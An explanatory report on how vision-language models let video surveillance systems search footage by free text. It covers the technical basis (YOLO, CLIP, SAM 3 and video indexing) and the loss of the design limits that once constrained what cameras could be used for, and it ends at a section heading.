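# Open-vocabulary visual search and the loss of purpose-built system limits

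## Why older video systems could do only what they were built for

Video analytics software examines camera footage and reports what is in it. Railways use it to monitor stations and tunnels, shops use it to notice customers who linger, and police use it to find one person in hours of recordings. For most of its history, the software could find only a short list of things that its developers had chosen beforehand, such as people, cars or licence plates. Vision-language models (VLMs) have changed that because they are trained on images and text together and can match images to text or describe them in words. A user can now type "man carrying a ladder" and search live or recorded video for him, often from cameras installed for a much narrower job.

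The loss of these limits makes video systems harder to approve, test, restrict or audit. If a camera system could not look for headscarves, nobody needed a rule against it. The rest of this report examines which safeguards relied on the system being unable to do more, what people have replaced them with, and how well the replacements work.

### What the detector puts out

A *closed-vocabulary detector* is a vision model that can output only a fixed list of categories, which its developers chose before training. In the first version of YOLO, now a large family of detectors, this list is built into the network's output. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that resizes each picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell, the network produces two candidate boxes, each described by five numbers: two for its position,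 two for its width and height, and one for the model's confidence that the box contains an object and fits it well. The network also produces one probability per category for each cell, such as the probability that an object there is a dog or a bus, assuming there is an object.

The standard photo collection that Redmon and colleagues used had 20 categories, so each cell yields 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers, and the whole picture yields 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470. To score a box for "dog", the software multiplies the box's confidence by the probability for "dog". It keeps the boxes that score above a threshold.

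The detector has only twenty categories. Rewording a request won't help a user find wheelchairs, because none of the 1,470 numbers stands for a wheelchair. The detector can still respond to an unlisted object, but only by labeling it as one of the listed categories. Axis, a Swedish camera maker, sells a program called AXIS Object Analytics that classifies moving objects as humans or vehicles. Axis warns in the manual that human-size animals can cause false alarms. A small van coming out from behind a wall can also cause one, because it can look tall and narrow like a person.

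Detectors of this kind are still in use. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the YOLO family, describes current YOLO systems as predominantly closed-vocabulary. The alternative is an *open-vocabulary detector*, a vision model that looks for whatever a text phrase describes, including things it wasn't specifically trained to label. It compares each object with the phrase instead of sorting objects into a fixed set of categories.

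### What it took to add a category

To add wheelchairs, a developer had to collect pictures of wheelchairs, have people label them, retrain the model, install the new version and add wheelchairs to the menu. *YOLOE-26* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026), a paper on a newer open-vocabulary model, calls this cycle impractical wherever the objects of interest keep changing.

Labelling took most of the effort. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, built a training collection with 91 categories. They drew up 272 candidates, partly by asking children aged four to eight to name everything they could see, then voted on them and dropped categories for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. Paid workers spent about 20,000 hours marking which categories appeared in 328,000 images and another 10,000 hours marking each individual object. Outlining took more than 22 hours per thousand objects,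 or some 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million. In total, labelling took over 900 hours per category. A company adding one category for one type of camera could spend far less time, since most detectors need boxes rather than outlines. Still, Gao, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Open Vocabulary Object Detection with Pseudo Bounding-Box Labels*, wrote that most detectors covered so few categories because of the human effort of drawing boxes.

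One commercial example is Flock Safety, an American company that supplies police with *licence-plate readers* (LPRs), roadside cameras that photograph vehicles and read their plates. In *Understanding Flock’s Testing and Development Program*, Josh Thomas (2026) wrote that when Tesla brought out the Cybertruck, an angular steel pickup, Flock "had to build a whole new ML [machine learning] algorithm to identify it". Thomas was defending Flock's practice of testing its software on live city cameras, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But his account fits the research papers, because the system could not name a new kind of object until someone had done more engineering work.

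An operator of the Axis program picks a scenario from a menu, such as an object crossing a line or staying too long in an area, and then ticks "human" or "vehicle" where the scenario calls for it. New abilities are added as new menu entries, such as one for people without hard hats, which is currently in beta. Adding a text box does not by itself expand what the software can recognise. Eagle Eye (2024), which sells cloud video management, let customers type their searches, but the software recognised only people, vehicles, handbags, backpacks, suitcases and bicycles, with a few attributes such as clothing colour. If a customer typed "person in car", the software dropped the word "car" and searched for a person.

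### "This camera counts cars"

The category list limited what the model could recognise, and the menu limited what an operator could request, which might be less than the model could do. Adding a category required a labelling project, so no one would build a system for a new use unless the use justified that work.

When software could not search footage, a person had to watch it, so human attention limited what could be found. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Jay Stanley (2019) pointed out that nobody watches the vast majority of stored video. He cited Justice Department experts who had found that most people's attention to a monitor falls below acceptable levels after 20 minutes. As a result, people's movements were recorded but remained "practically obscure", a phrase Stanley borrowed from law.

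Suppose a town puts a camera at a junction and has it assessed. Following the Axis manual, the technician chooses line-crossing counts, unticks "human", names the scenario "Count vehicles", draws a line across the road, and has the system send an email for every hundred vehicles. The assessor writes "this camera counts cars". Because the software cannot pick out people with protest signs, the town needs no policy on who may search for them, and no one has to check whether the search works equally well on everybody. The assessor has also recorded the *intended purpose*, the use for which a provider says a system is meant, and many legal duties depend on that.

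Some of these limits are harder to remove than others. Protest signs are not among the objects the system can detect, and adding them would require a new model. The system ignores pedestrians only because a technician turned that option off.

A *design limit* is something a system cannot do because nobody built or trained it to do it. A *permission limit* is something a system could do but that its settings, rules or contract forbid. If a system isn't counting pedestrians, a passer-by cannot tell which kind of limit is the reason. Getting past a design limit takes data, money and a new model, whereas getting past a permission limit may take only one login, and the person who does it can put the setting back the same afternoon. An assessor can check a design limit against the system's category list and check again when the software changes, but a permission limit needs monitoring for as long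 as the system runs.

Vendors do not always make clear whether a system is unable to do something or just not permitted to do it. Thomas writes that Flock's LPR cameras "never allow" searches for people, a feature that Flock does offer on its video cameras. The word "allow" suggests a matter of permission. There may also be a technical obstacle, but he mentions none, so an assessor could only guess that the limit is part of the design.

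The sentence "this camera counts cars" had a second weakness, which predates VLMs. Only the counting software was limited to counting cars. The camera records everyone who crosses the junction, and if the town keeps the recordings, a later program can search them. Stanley pointed out in 2019 that AI search would extend to old footage from cameras that never had any analytics. So the assessor also needed to ask about *data reach*, meaning the cameras, stored footage and other records that one query can draw on. If the town keeps only the counts, which the Axis program stores for 35 days, the sentence is fairly accurate. If it keeps a month of video, the sentence describes only one program running on the camera.

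### What vision-language models change

Stanley returned to the subject six years later in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), arguing that VLMs make video analytics more capable, cheaper and easier to use.

He argues that vision-language models (VLMs) are more capable because they have general knowledge. Developers had to show an older model huge numbers of labelled pictures of horses and elephants before it could tell them apart. A VLM might find a zebra without ever having seen a picture of one, because its training text included the fact that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. It is therefore not limited to a fixed list of categories.

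Stanley cited the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated in December 2024 that Google's Gemini model could analyse all 68,000 images in his photo library for $1.68. Streaming video to the model appeared to cost roughly 10 cents an hour. At that rate, monitoring one camera around the clock costs $2.40 a day, or just under $900 a year, without the lapses in attention that a human watcher can have after 20 minutes. Many newer systems analyse footage once and keep the results, so they don't have to repeat the work for each search. They turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an image or phrase. Images and phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The stored embeddings, labels or captions form a *video index*, which lets people search footage without replaying it.

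Newer video systems are easy to use because they accept plain language. A *free-text query* is a search typed in ordinary words instead of chosen from a menu, such as Stanley's example of a man in a purple shirt with a violin case. A *standing alert* is a query that keeps running on live video and notifies the user of each match. Stanley's examples range from "text me if the dog jumps on the couch" to "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". An older system could run the second alert only if a developer had been willing to build it, but now a user can set it up by typing the request.

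The price argument is the strongest of the three because anyone can check the arithmetic, although the figures are for a general-purpose AI service in early 2025, not a finished security product. For capability, Stanley relied partly on people with a commercial interest, including the chief executive of the security analytics company Ambient.ai, who called the shift the most significant in the history of the field. Stanley also acknowledged failures, citing a test of one VLM product by the trade publication IPVM, which found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Poor accuracy does not restore the protection that design limits gave, because those limits prevented anyone from running the search at all, while an unreliable search still runs and may return the wrong person.

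Alongside its older program that classifies humans and vehicles, Axis now offers *Free-text search*, which lets users of its video management software search recordings "using your own words instead of predefined filters". It comes with moderation and logging. Here, a *query filter* means software that blocks, or warns about, certain searches before they run. A *query log* is the record of who searched for what, when, on which cameras and for what stated reason. The filter is a permission limit that replaces the category list. The log doesn't block searches, but it can help someone notice misuse afterwards.

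### The old limits had gaps

Systems with a closed list could still search for people by appearance. Stanley's 2019 report, written before open-vocabulary systems, already described searches by clothing. New York's Domain Awareness System, which the police built with Microsoft and connected to 6,000 cameras, could search recorded video for someone in a red baseball cap or blue pants, according to a 2013 press report. Fujitsu offered software that labelled pedestrians "Suit_blue" or "T Shirt_white". IBM offered a way to pick people out by skin tone, which shows that a closed list can include very objectionable categories.

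Search for carried objects was slightly less advanced. Stanley listed such objects among the data that cameras could collect, and he imagined a future search for nervous-looking Hispanic men with briefcases. Part of that search is now sold commercially too. BriefCam's *Video Analytics for Law Enforcement*, a product page for software that condenses and filters recorded video, lists "bag", "color", gender, and child or adult among the software's filters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained user manuals for such products, reports that dozens of police departments use BriefCam, for instance to search hours of footage for a backpack of a particular colour.

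Filters can also be combined, so a menu with ten colours for the upper body, ten for the lower body and two genders allows 200 descriptions of a person, which is plenty for following someone through a crowd. But because the list was closed, an assessor could read all of it, work out the combinations, and object to a filter such as "skin tone" before the town signed the contract. A free-text query has no such list, so the purpose statement and the accuracy test both need another starting point.

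## How a detector learns to accept any phrase

For each category, the last layer of a closed-vocabulary detector has a set of weights, numbers fixed during training, that it uses to score each box. An open-vocabulary detector replaces these weights with numbers computed from whatever phrase the user types. This works only if the software can compare the numbers for a phrase with the numbers for a picture, which developers make possible by training on pictures and text together.

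### Training on captions

OpenAI's CLIP made this approach widely useful. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, using the text that already accompanied each one, so nobody had to label them for the purpose. To cover many subjects, the researchers looked for pictures whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 picture-text pairs per term. The list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

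CLIP has two encoders. One turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Before training, these numbers are meaningless. During training, the software takes a batch of N picture-caption pairs and scores the similarity of every picture to every caption, which fills an N-by-N table. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N are mismatches. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had about 1.07 billion entries. *Contrastive training* adjusts both encoders to raise the scores on the diagonal and lower the others.

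The score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the numbers in matching positions, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both embeddings. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP then divides the cosine by a *temperature*, a small number that training also adjusts, which exaggerates the differences between scores. If s(i, j) is the result for picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

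loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)) ÷ (exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, N))) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is a *softmax*, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss is close to 0 if the true caption's share is close to 1, and 4.6 if its share is 0.01. CLIP averages this loss over all pictures, does the same for each caption against all pictures, and takes the mean of the two averages.

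Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. That model learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection, three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted the words in no particular order. Switching from prediction to matching made learning another four times more efficient. The finished CLIP equalled the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known older network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

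CLIP also picked up some ability to read text in pictures, work out where a photo was taken and recognise actions in video. OpenAI had not collected separate training data for each of these tasks, because the captions covered them. An assessor therefore can't infer the abilities of a system built on such a model from the vendor's intended use.

### Adding a fourth phrase

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses made-up ones with three. Suppose a junction camera records a woman in a wheelchair, and the image encoder turns that part of the picture into (2, 2, 1). The operator has entered the phrases "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian". Every embedding here has length 3 (for the image, √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3), so each cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by 9. For "pedestrian", with the embedding (0, 3, 0), the cosine is (2×0 + 2×3 + 1×0) ÷ 9 = 0.67.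 The temperature is 0.1, close to the 0.07 at which CLIP's training started.

| Phrase | Embedding | Cosine | exp(cosine ÷ 0.1) | Share among three | Share among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (2, −2, 1) | 0.11 | 3 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| bicycle | (2, 1, −2) | 0.44 | 85 | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| pedestrian | (0, 3, 0) | 0.67 | 786 | 89.9% | 9.7% |
| wheelchair | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 7,251 | – | 89.2% |

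With three phrases, "pedestrian" scores well above the other two. When the operator adds "wheelchair", the text encoder turns the word into (2, 1, 2). Its cosine with the picture is 8 ÷ 9, and it receives 89 per cent of the total. Adding the phrase requires no labelling or retraining, and the picture's embedding is still (2, 2, 1).

Softmax shares always add up to 100 per cent, so if the operator in the example had typed only "car", it would have got 100 per cent whatever the camera had recorded. A search for one phrase therefore needs a score that can be low for every object in the picture.

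Wording matters too, because two phrases with the same meaning get similar but not identical embeddings. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how much difference this makes. Two raters checked 313 wordings that were meant to be equivalent, and 306 passed as natural and truly equivalent.

### From whole pictures to boxes

CLIP compares a caption with a whole picture, but a camera operator wants to know where the wheelchair is. ViLD (2021) and OWL-ViT (2022) solved this by replacing a detector's learned category weights with text embeddings. The detector computes an embedding for each region and compares it with the embedding of "wheelchair", just as in the table. This works only if the region embeddings fit CLIP's. ViLD fits them through *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. OWL-ViT starts from an image encoder already trained contrastively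 and adds parts that predict boxes.

GLIP and Grounding DINO, which followed in 2022 and 2023, treat detection as *phrase grounding*, the task of linking each phrase in a text to the region it describes. A category list becomes another text to ground, so the same model can learn from both detection data and captions. Many phrases in one text can interfere with each other. Grounding DINO therefore encodes them separately within the text, as *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) explains.

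YOLO-World gave YOLO a text input in 2024. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), it feeds CLIP's text embeddings into a YOLO detector and runs in real time, but loses some accuracy in exchange for speed. A vendor can also compute the embeddings once for a chosen list of phrases and limit the detector to that list again.

### SAM 3: one phrase, every match

Meta released SAM 3 in November 2025. The model takes a *concept prompt*, which can be a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example that the user marks with a box, or both (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). It finds every matching object and outputs a mask of the exact pixels each one covers. In video, it also keeps track of which object is which.

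SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters, most of them in its image and text encoders. Meta first trained these encoders contrastively, as OpenAI had trained CLIP, but on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. In the worked example, the software compared the picture with the phrase only at the end, by computing a cosine. SAM 3 combines them earlier, in a *fusion encoder*. The image encoder produces one embedding for each small patch of the picture, and the fusion encoder's six layers adjust these embeddings according to the phrase. A patch showing a wheel therefore has a different embedding after a search for "wheelchair" than after a search for "bus".

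A decoder then makes 200 proposals, each with a box, a mask and a score for how well the object matches the phrase. SAM 3 needs only one score per proposal because the phrase is the only category, whereas the first YOLO needed a probability for every category.

Each extra phrase adds computation in this design, because the image encoder runs once per frame but the later stages run again for every phrase. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for turning the class list into a list of words. A video index avoids this repeated computation for long recordings.

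One example box raised SAM 3's accuracy from 54.7 to 76.0 on LVIS, a test collection with about 1,200 categories, when Carion and colleagues counted only pictures that contained the object. The box also lets a user search for a garment without naming it, so a text filter has no words to check.

### Is it there at all?

SAM 3 handles the single-phrase problem with a *presence token*, an extra element in the decoder that looks at the whole picture and estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in it. Each proposal then only has to estimate whether it is a match, assuming that there is one. The final score is the product:

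p(proposal matches phrase) = p(proposal matches phrase, given that the phrase applies somewhere in the picture) × p(phrase applies somewhere in the picture)

Suppose an operator searches for "wheelchair" in a picture that contains only a pram, and the pram is the best candidate, with a score of 0.9. If the presence score is 0.1, the product is 0.09, below the threshold of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use in their main tests, so the search returns nothing. If the presence score were 0.9, the product would be 0.81 and the search would return the pram. A developer can also fix the presence score at 1. The researchers suggest this for counting objects known to be in the picture, but on a live camera it would turn the best candidate in every frame into a likely match.

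The presence token can also block detection of objects that the model could have found. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) found that for phrases such as "transparent object", the part of SAM 3 that marks matching pixels often responds even though a low presence score blocks every detection. Their add-on, UNVEIL, trains a copy of that part along with a new presence component, and it scored higher than the other models they compared on all seven of their tasks. When someone tests a system by typing phrases into it, a search that finds nothing may therefore not show a design limit. The model may already represent the concept, and a modest amount of extra training could make it searchable.

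### Following objects through video

In video, SAM 3 runs the detector and a tracker on each frame. The tracker stores how each object looked in earlier frames and uses this to predict its mask in the current one. SAM 3 then matches the predicted masks with the new detections by how much they overlap, and any detection without a match starts a new track.

A single mistaken detection could start a false track, so SAM 3 delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second at normal speed. Each frame in which a detection confirms the track adds 1 to the track's score, and each frame without one subtracts 1. If a new track's score is below zero at the end of the delay, the software deletes the track. If an older track's score falls below zero, the software hides the track from the output but keeps it in memory in case later detections confirm it.

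As an example of the problem, Carion and colleagues describe a person entering the frame hands first, when the detector can't yet tell whether the person is a man or a woman. The design assumes that people will search by gender, and the system corrects early guesses as more of the person comes into view.

### Four million phrases

To train SAM 3, Meta needed pictures in which someone had marked every object that fits a phrase. The model's main training set has 52 million masks in 5.2 million pictures and covers 4 million different phrases, whereas the hand-labelled COCO collection has 91 categories.

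Meta built the training data by giving AI more and more of the work. In the first phase, one model wrote captions, a parser extracted noun phrases from them, other models proposed masks, and people checked the results. This produced 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs. Meta then used those human decisions to train versions of its Llama 3.2 model as *AI verifiers*, which judge whether a mask is good and whether any object is missing. People concentrated on the cases that failed, and the second phase added 122 million pairs. Later phases added new kinds of pictures and 52,500 videos. In a test on food and drink, which neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had been trained on, each pair took an average of 23 seconds with AI help, compared with 90 seconds for people working alone.

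In 88.5 per cent of the pairs, the phrase is a negative, meaning it describes something that isn't in the picture. Many are *hard negatives*, which Meta chose because an earlier SAM 3 got them wrong. For a picture of a grey Siamese cat, the software might generate "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and it keeps the phrase if SAM 3 marks the Siamese anyway. In one experiment, adding 30 hard negatives per picture raised the score for judging whether an object is present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. In another, the presence token raised it from 0.77 to 0.82. The experiments started from different models, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but a detector that accepts any phrase needs a lot of training on phrases that match nothing in the picture.

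### Accuracy, speed and successors

SAM 3 scored 48.8 for masks on LVIS (48.5 in the paper's results table), against 38.5 for DINO-X, the best earlier model. The score is *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects, outlines them accurately and raises fewer false alarms. The test was *zero-shot*, meaning that neither model had trained on LVIS. SAM 3's lead was much smaller for boxes, at 53.6 against 52.4. Someone searching for a person in a crowd needs the right box more than a perfect outline, so the box result is the better guide to what SAM 3 adds to video search.

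On an H200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process a picture with more than 100 detected objects. At that rate, one chip could search for a single phrase on about 33 cameras, at one picture per second each. Tracking is slower because the computation grows with the number of objects. One chip can track about five objects in near real time, and Meta used eight chips to track 64 objects at 30 frames per second. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), a March update, processes up to 16 tracked objects together. This doubles the speed for videos with a moderate number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames per second on one of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

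Several newer models beat SAM 3 at particular tasks. *Falcon Perception* (2026) shows cleaner masks than SAM 3 for prompts that involve written text, positions or relations between objects. Its model is weaker at judging whether an object is present, scoring 0.64 against SAM 3's 0.82. *VL-SAM-V3* (2026) describes a detector that looks up visual examples to supplement the text. The detector scored 53.4 on a small LVIS test set and 43.5 on a larger one, so it has no clear lead over SAM 3, which scored 53.6 for boxes.

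The biggest change since SAM 3 comes from general-purpose models. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) uses Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash to find objects and draw their outlines as curves, with no component trained for segmentation. On a sample of LVIS pictures, SAM 3 drew much better masks, with an average precision of 62.2 against Gemini's 47.2. On RF-100VL, a collection of 100 specialised datasets, Gemini scored 31.4 and SAM 3 scored 14.2. Hamdi's method can take up to 18 calls to the large model for one picture, which is too slow and expensive for many live cameras but may be acceptable for a few hundred stored frames. The method improves without retraining when a better model is substituted, so a camera system built this way could gain new abilities overnight if a supplier updated its model.

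### Longer requests, events and intentions

SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases with one or two attributes. It can handle "a hardcover book" but not, according to Meta, "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf". Actions are also a weak point. When labelling video, Meta's annotators checked that phrases contained no action that might change during the clip.

A second model can get around SAM 3's restriction to noun phrases. Carion and colleagues also describe SAM 3 Agent, in which a *generative VLM*, which writes text, breaks the user's request into noun phrases, sends them to SAM 3, checks the resulting masks and tries again if they look wrong. Meta's example of such a request is "people sitting down, but not holding a gift box in their hands". On ReasonSeg, a test in which the user describes an object indirectly, the agent's masks overlapped the correct ones by 77.0 per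 cent on average, compared with 65.0 for the best earlier system. Because the restriction applies to SAM 3 as a component, an assessor who finds it in the documentation still has to ask what else the vendor has connected to the model.

A generative VLM can also answer questions about footage directly. The software picks some frames, and an image encoder turns the patches of each frame into embeddings. Another layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words, so the model receives the frames and the question as one sequence. It then assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, chooses one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

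Meta's AI verifiers give answers that software can act on. A verifier receives a picture with the proposed masks or boxes drawn on it and a multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability of each answer letter. When Carion and colleagues replaced SAM 3's presence score with one from a verifier, the system's rating for judging presence rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Meta also used a generative VLM to choose training videos by asking a series of questions about each clip and keeping the clips with the most "yes" answers. A standing alert could work the same way, with a question such as "has someone left a bag behind?" and a threshold on the probability of "yes".

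The model receives the frames in order, so it can use the changes between them to answer questions about events. A question can express relations through ordinary grammar, so "a man handing a bag to a woman" and "a woman handing a bag to a man" are different requests.

Intentions are harder to detect because they aren't visible in the picture. One ReasonSeg item describes how people brew tea, and the task is to find the container someone will most likely use next to pour the water. Hamdi's system marks a container using the objects on the table and general knowledge about tea. It scored 71.5 for overlap on the whole test, while SAM 3 alone scored 9.9. The same method would produce an answer to "is this man about to steal a car?" But a man who tries a car door may be a thief or may have mistaken the car for his own, and the frames can look the same. The model's answer would depend on what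 people have written about similar scenes. Every ReasonSeg question has an agreed correct object, so a high score is little evidence that a model can judge a stranger's intentions.

These models used to be poor at locating objects precisely, and *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (2026) still listed this as a common weakness in April. They have improved since. In Hamdi's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.2 on ReasonSeg without a segmentation model, slightly ahead of SAM 3 Agent running on Gemini-3.7-Flash, which scored 72.4.

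### The training data still sets limits

A model that accepts any phrase won't necessarily find what the phrase describes. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 does badly on specialised concepts such as aircraft types and medical terms, and on unusual kinds of pictures such as thermal images. On the RF-100VL benchmark, it scored 15.2 with text alone and 36.5 after training on ten examples. A town with thermal cameras might therefore get poor results from a model that works well with ordinary ones.

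An experiment with food and drink shows how much a detector's ability depends on its training data. Carion and colleagues trained a smaller version of SAM 3 on existing public datasets, and it scored 20.5 out of 100 on detailed food terms. Adding machine-labelled pictures that didn't target food raised the score to 30.1. Adding Meta's main training set, which includes detailed food terms, raised it to 53.3. People scored 77.3.

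Meta also used training data to discourage certain searches. It included slurs as negative examples, so that the model would learn to find nothing when someone types one. It tried to do the same for judgements about people that can't be confirmed from an image, such as "a smart person" or "a dull person". This training comes closer to a design limit than a word filter does, because its effect is part of the model's weights. But it doesn't cover "woman in a headscarf", which is neither a slur nor a judgement. Meta has also published the weights and the code for further training, so a developer could probably remove the restriction.

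The same tools reduce the human work needed to extend the model to new subjects. In another experiment, Carion and colleagues left food and drink out of the training of both SAM 3 and the AI verifiers, then had these models label food pictures without human help. At first, a model trained on those labels and general data did slightly worse than one trained on labels that people had checked and corrected, but it caught up as the data grew. A vendor whose detector can't yet find some kind of object may now be able to label training images with computing time instead of hundreds of hours of human work.

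## How recorded video becomes searchable by text

A town that keeps one frame a second from 100 cameras for 30 days has about 259 million pictures. Running a detector such as SAM 3 on all of them for every new phrase would be slow and expensive, so most search products build a video index when the footage arrives and search only the index.

The manual for one such system, NVIDIA's *Search Workflow*, describes each step. NVIDIA publishes the software as a blueprint for other companies to adapt, so an assessor may find its default settings in a product with another brand name.

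### From the camera to the index

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the software doesn't index each one separately. It might keep one frame a second, or cut the video into short chunks and describe each chunk as a whole. This first step affects what a search can find. If one man hands another a packet in half a second, a system that keeps one frame a second may have no picture of the handover.

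A detector then finds objects, a tracker links each object from frame to frame, and the software cuts out the rectangle around each one. These *crops* matter because a pedestrian may fill one per cent of the picture and barely affect the embedding of the whole scene. An embedding of the crop describes only the pedestrian, including their clothes and anything in their hands.

The detector at this stage can be an old closed-vocabulary one. It only has to find "person", because the search for a headscarf or a protest badge happens later, on the crop's embedding. An assessor therefore can't determine the limits of the search from the detector's category list, even if it contains only "person" and "vehicle".

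NVIDIA's software uses a video encoder to turn each chunk of video into an embedding that reflects what is happening, such as someone carrying boxes. It also uses an image encoder to turn each tracked object into an embedding of 1,152 numbers that reflects what the object looks like. The database stores both embeddings with the camera's name, the time and an ID number for each object, so that a match can be traced to a clip.

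To save space, the software can be set to skip storing a new embedding if it is similar to the most recent ones, for example the last three. A car that stays parked all night then takes up very little of the index. But a search can't return a moment that the software skipped, and NVIDIA warns that a search may return only part of a static 30-second scene. An investigator therefore can't conclude from a gap in the results that the car had left.

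### From a phrase to a list of clips

A text encoder turns the user's phrase into an embedding, and the database looks for the stored embeddings with the highest cosine similarity to it. NVIDIA's software shows the ten most similar results by default, even if the footage contains nothing like what the user asked for. The user can set a minimum similarity, but the right value varies with the footage.

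Some queries describe both appearance and movement, such as "a white van overtaking a cyclist". A single frame can show the van's colour but can hardly show it overtaking. In *Systems and methods for retrieving relevant video footage* (2026), a Verizon patent for searching dashcam recordings, Taccari, Marchetti and colleagues propose using a language model to split such a query into an appearance part ("white van" and "cyclist") and a motion part ("overtaking"). The system compares the appearance part with embeddings of single frames and the motion part with embeddings of video segments, then takes a weighted average of the two scores.

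Suppose one segment shows a white van parked beside a cyclist and scores 0.9 for appearance and 0.2 for motion. Another shows a greyish van overtaking and scores 0.8 and 0.7. With equal weights, the averages are 0.55 and 0.75, so the overtaking van comes first. If appearance gets nine tenths of the weight, the averages are 0.83 and 0.79, and the parked van comes first. The patent also allows the system to use GPS position, time and other labels. It contains no test results, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

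NVIDIA's software handles mixed requests in two steps. It searches for the action first, then reorders the candidates by appearance with this default formula:

score = 1 ÷ (rank in the action search + 60) + 0.5 × appearance score

In the action search, first place scores 1 ÷ 61 = 0.0164 and tenth place scores 1 ÷ 70 = 0.0143, a gap of about 0.002. If appearance scores run from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.005 in appearance is enough to move the tenth-place clip ahead of the first. So the action search picks the candidates, and appearance almost entirely decides their order. A user who asks for "a person with a green jacket carrying boxes" may see the greenest jacket at the top, even if that clip was the weakest match for carrying boxes.

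A generative VLM then checks the top five clips. It breaks the query into criteria, marks each as true or false, and rejects the clip if any criterion is false. By default, rejected clips stay in the list below the confirmed ones, and clips six to ten are not checked. These steps run only when the user types into the chat panel, where the user can also switch the check off. The product's ordinary search box only compares chunk embeddings.

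In the last step, a person watches the clips. The reviewer can reject a wrong match but can't notice a missing one, because if the search returns ten clips, the eleventh never appears on the screen. The reviewer also has to check the times, because NVIDIA's software by default counts time in uploaded files from midnight on 1 January 2025, regardless of when the camera recorded them.

### Embeddings against captions

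A system can store text instead of embeddings. A generative VLM captions each picture, and an ordinary text database searches the captions. *Needle in a case* (Faber, Żurek and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs for police work on seized phones and computers. Most of the team works at a university in Krakow, and one member works at Poland's Internal Security Agency.

The researchers combined nine public collections into a set of 82,538 images. The largest parts were 31,783 everyday photographs and 28,470 pictures from the war in Ukraine, and the rest included memes, weapons, vehicles, selfies and screenshots. The embedding design used a small CLIP model with about 88 million parameters. The caption design used PaliGemma 2, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, prompted with the single word "caption". The researchers also tested the captions with a list of synonyms added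 to the search.

The team ran 33 queries. For example, if 13 images in the set showed a gun in a holster, they counted how many of the first 13 results were right. The table gives the average share of relevant images that each design found this way.

| Type of query | Queries | Captions | Captions with synonyms | CLIP embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as "gun on a table" | 19 | 5% | 6% | 38% |
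| Attributes, such as "a red sedan car" | 10 | 3% | 5% | 59% |
| Kinds of screenshot | 4 | under 1% | 12% | 75% |

The captions were often correct but worded differently from the query. PaliGemma 2 tended to write "person" where the query had "man", so a search for "man holding a pistol" found only 5 of 440 images. Adding synonyms raised that to 55, while CLIP found 182. For WhatsApp screenshots, the model wrote something like "a page displaying a conversation", which doesn't contain the name of the app. The text database also ignored small words such as "in", so a search for "gun in a holster" couldn't use the relation between the gun and the holster.

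CLIP's failures were harder to predict. It found none of the 43 relevant images for "person holding a rifle", but three of the seven for "person using a sniper rifle". For "Black person with a gun", only two of the eight relevant images were in the first eight results. For "a person carrying a suspicious bag", only one of the four relevant images was in the top four, but all four were in the top 13, which few investigators would mind looking through. When the team searched for Messenger screenshots, CLIP returned WhatsApp ones with lower scores.

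The numbers may not carry over to street cameras, because the images were mostly ordinary photographs, with none of the distant, blurred figures common in a junction camera's recordings. Both models are also small and old by late 2026 standards, and Faber and colleagues expect that a more specific captioning instruction would help. But the captions failed for a more general reason, which is that a text search depends on words chosen before the question came up.

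Captions were also much slower to produce. PaliGemma 2 took 27.5 hours to process the collection, or 1.2 seconds per image, while CLIP took about five minutes, or 3.5 milliseconds per image. On the team's hardware, the captioning model couldn't have kept up with one camera at one frame a second, while CLIP could have handled nearly 300 such cameras. Searching was faster with captions, at 6 to 50 milliseconds per query against 2.2 seconds for CLIP, but few users would care about the difference.

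### Asking a VLM directly, or letting an agent choose

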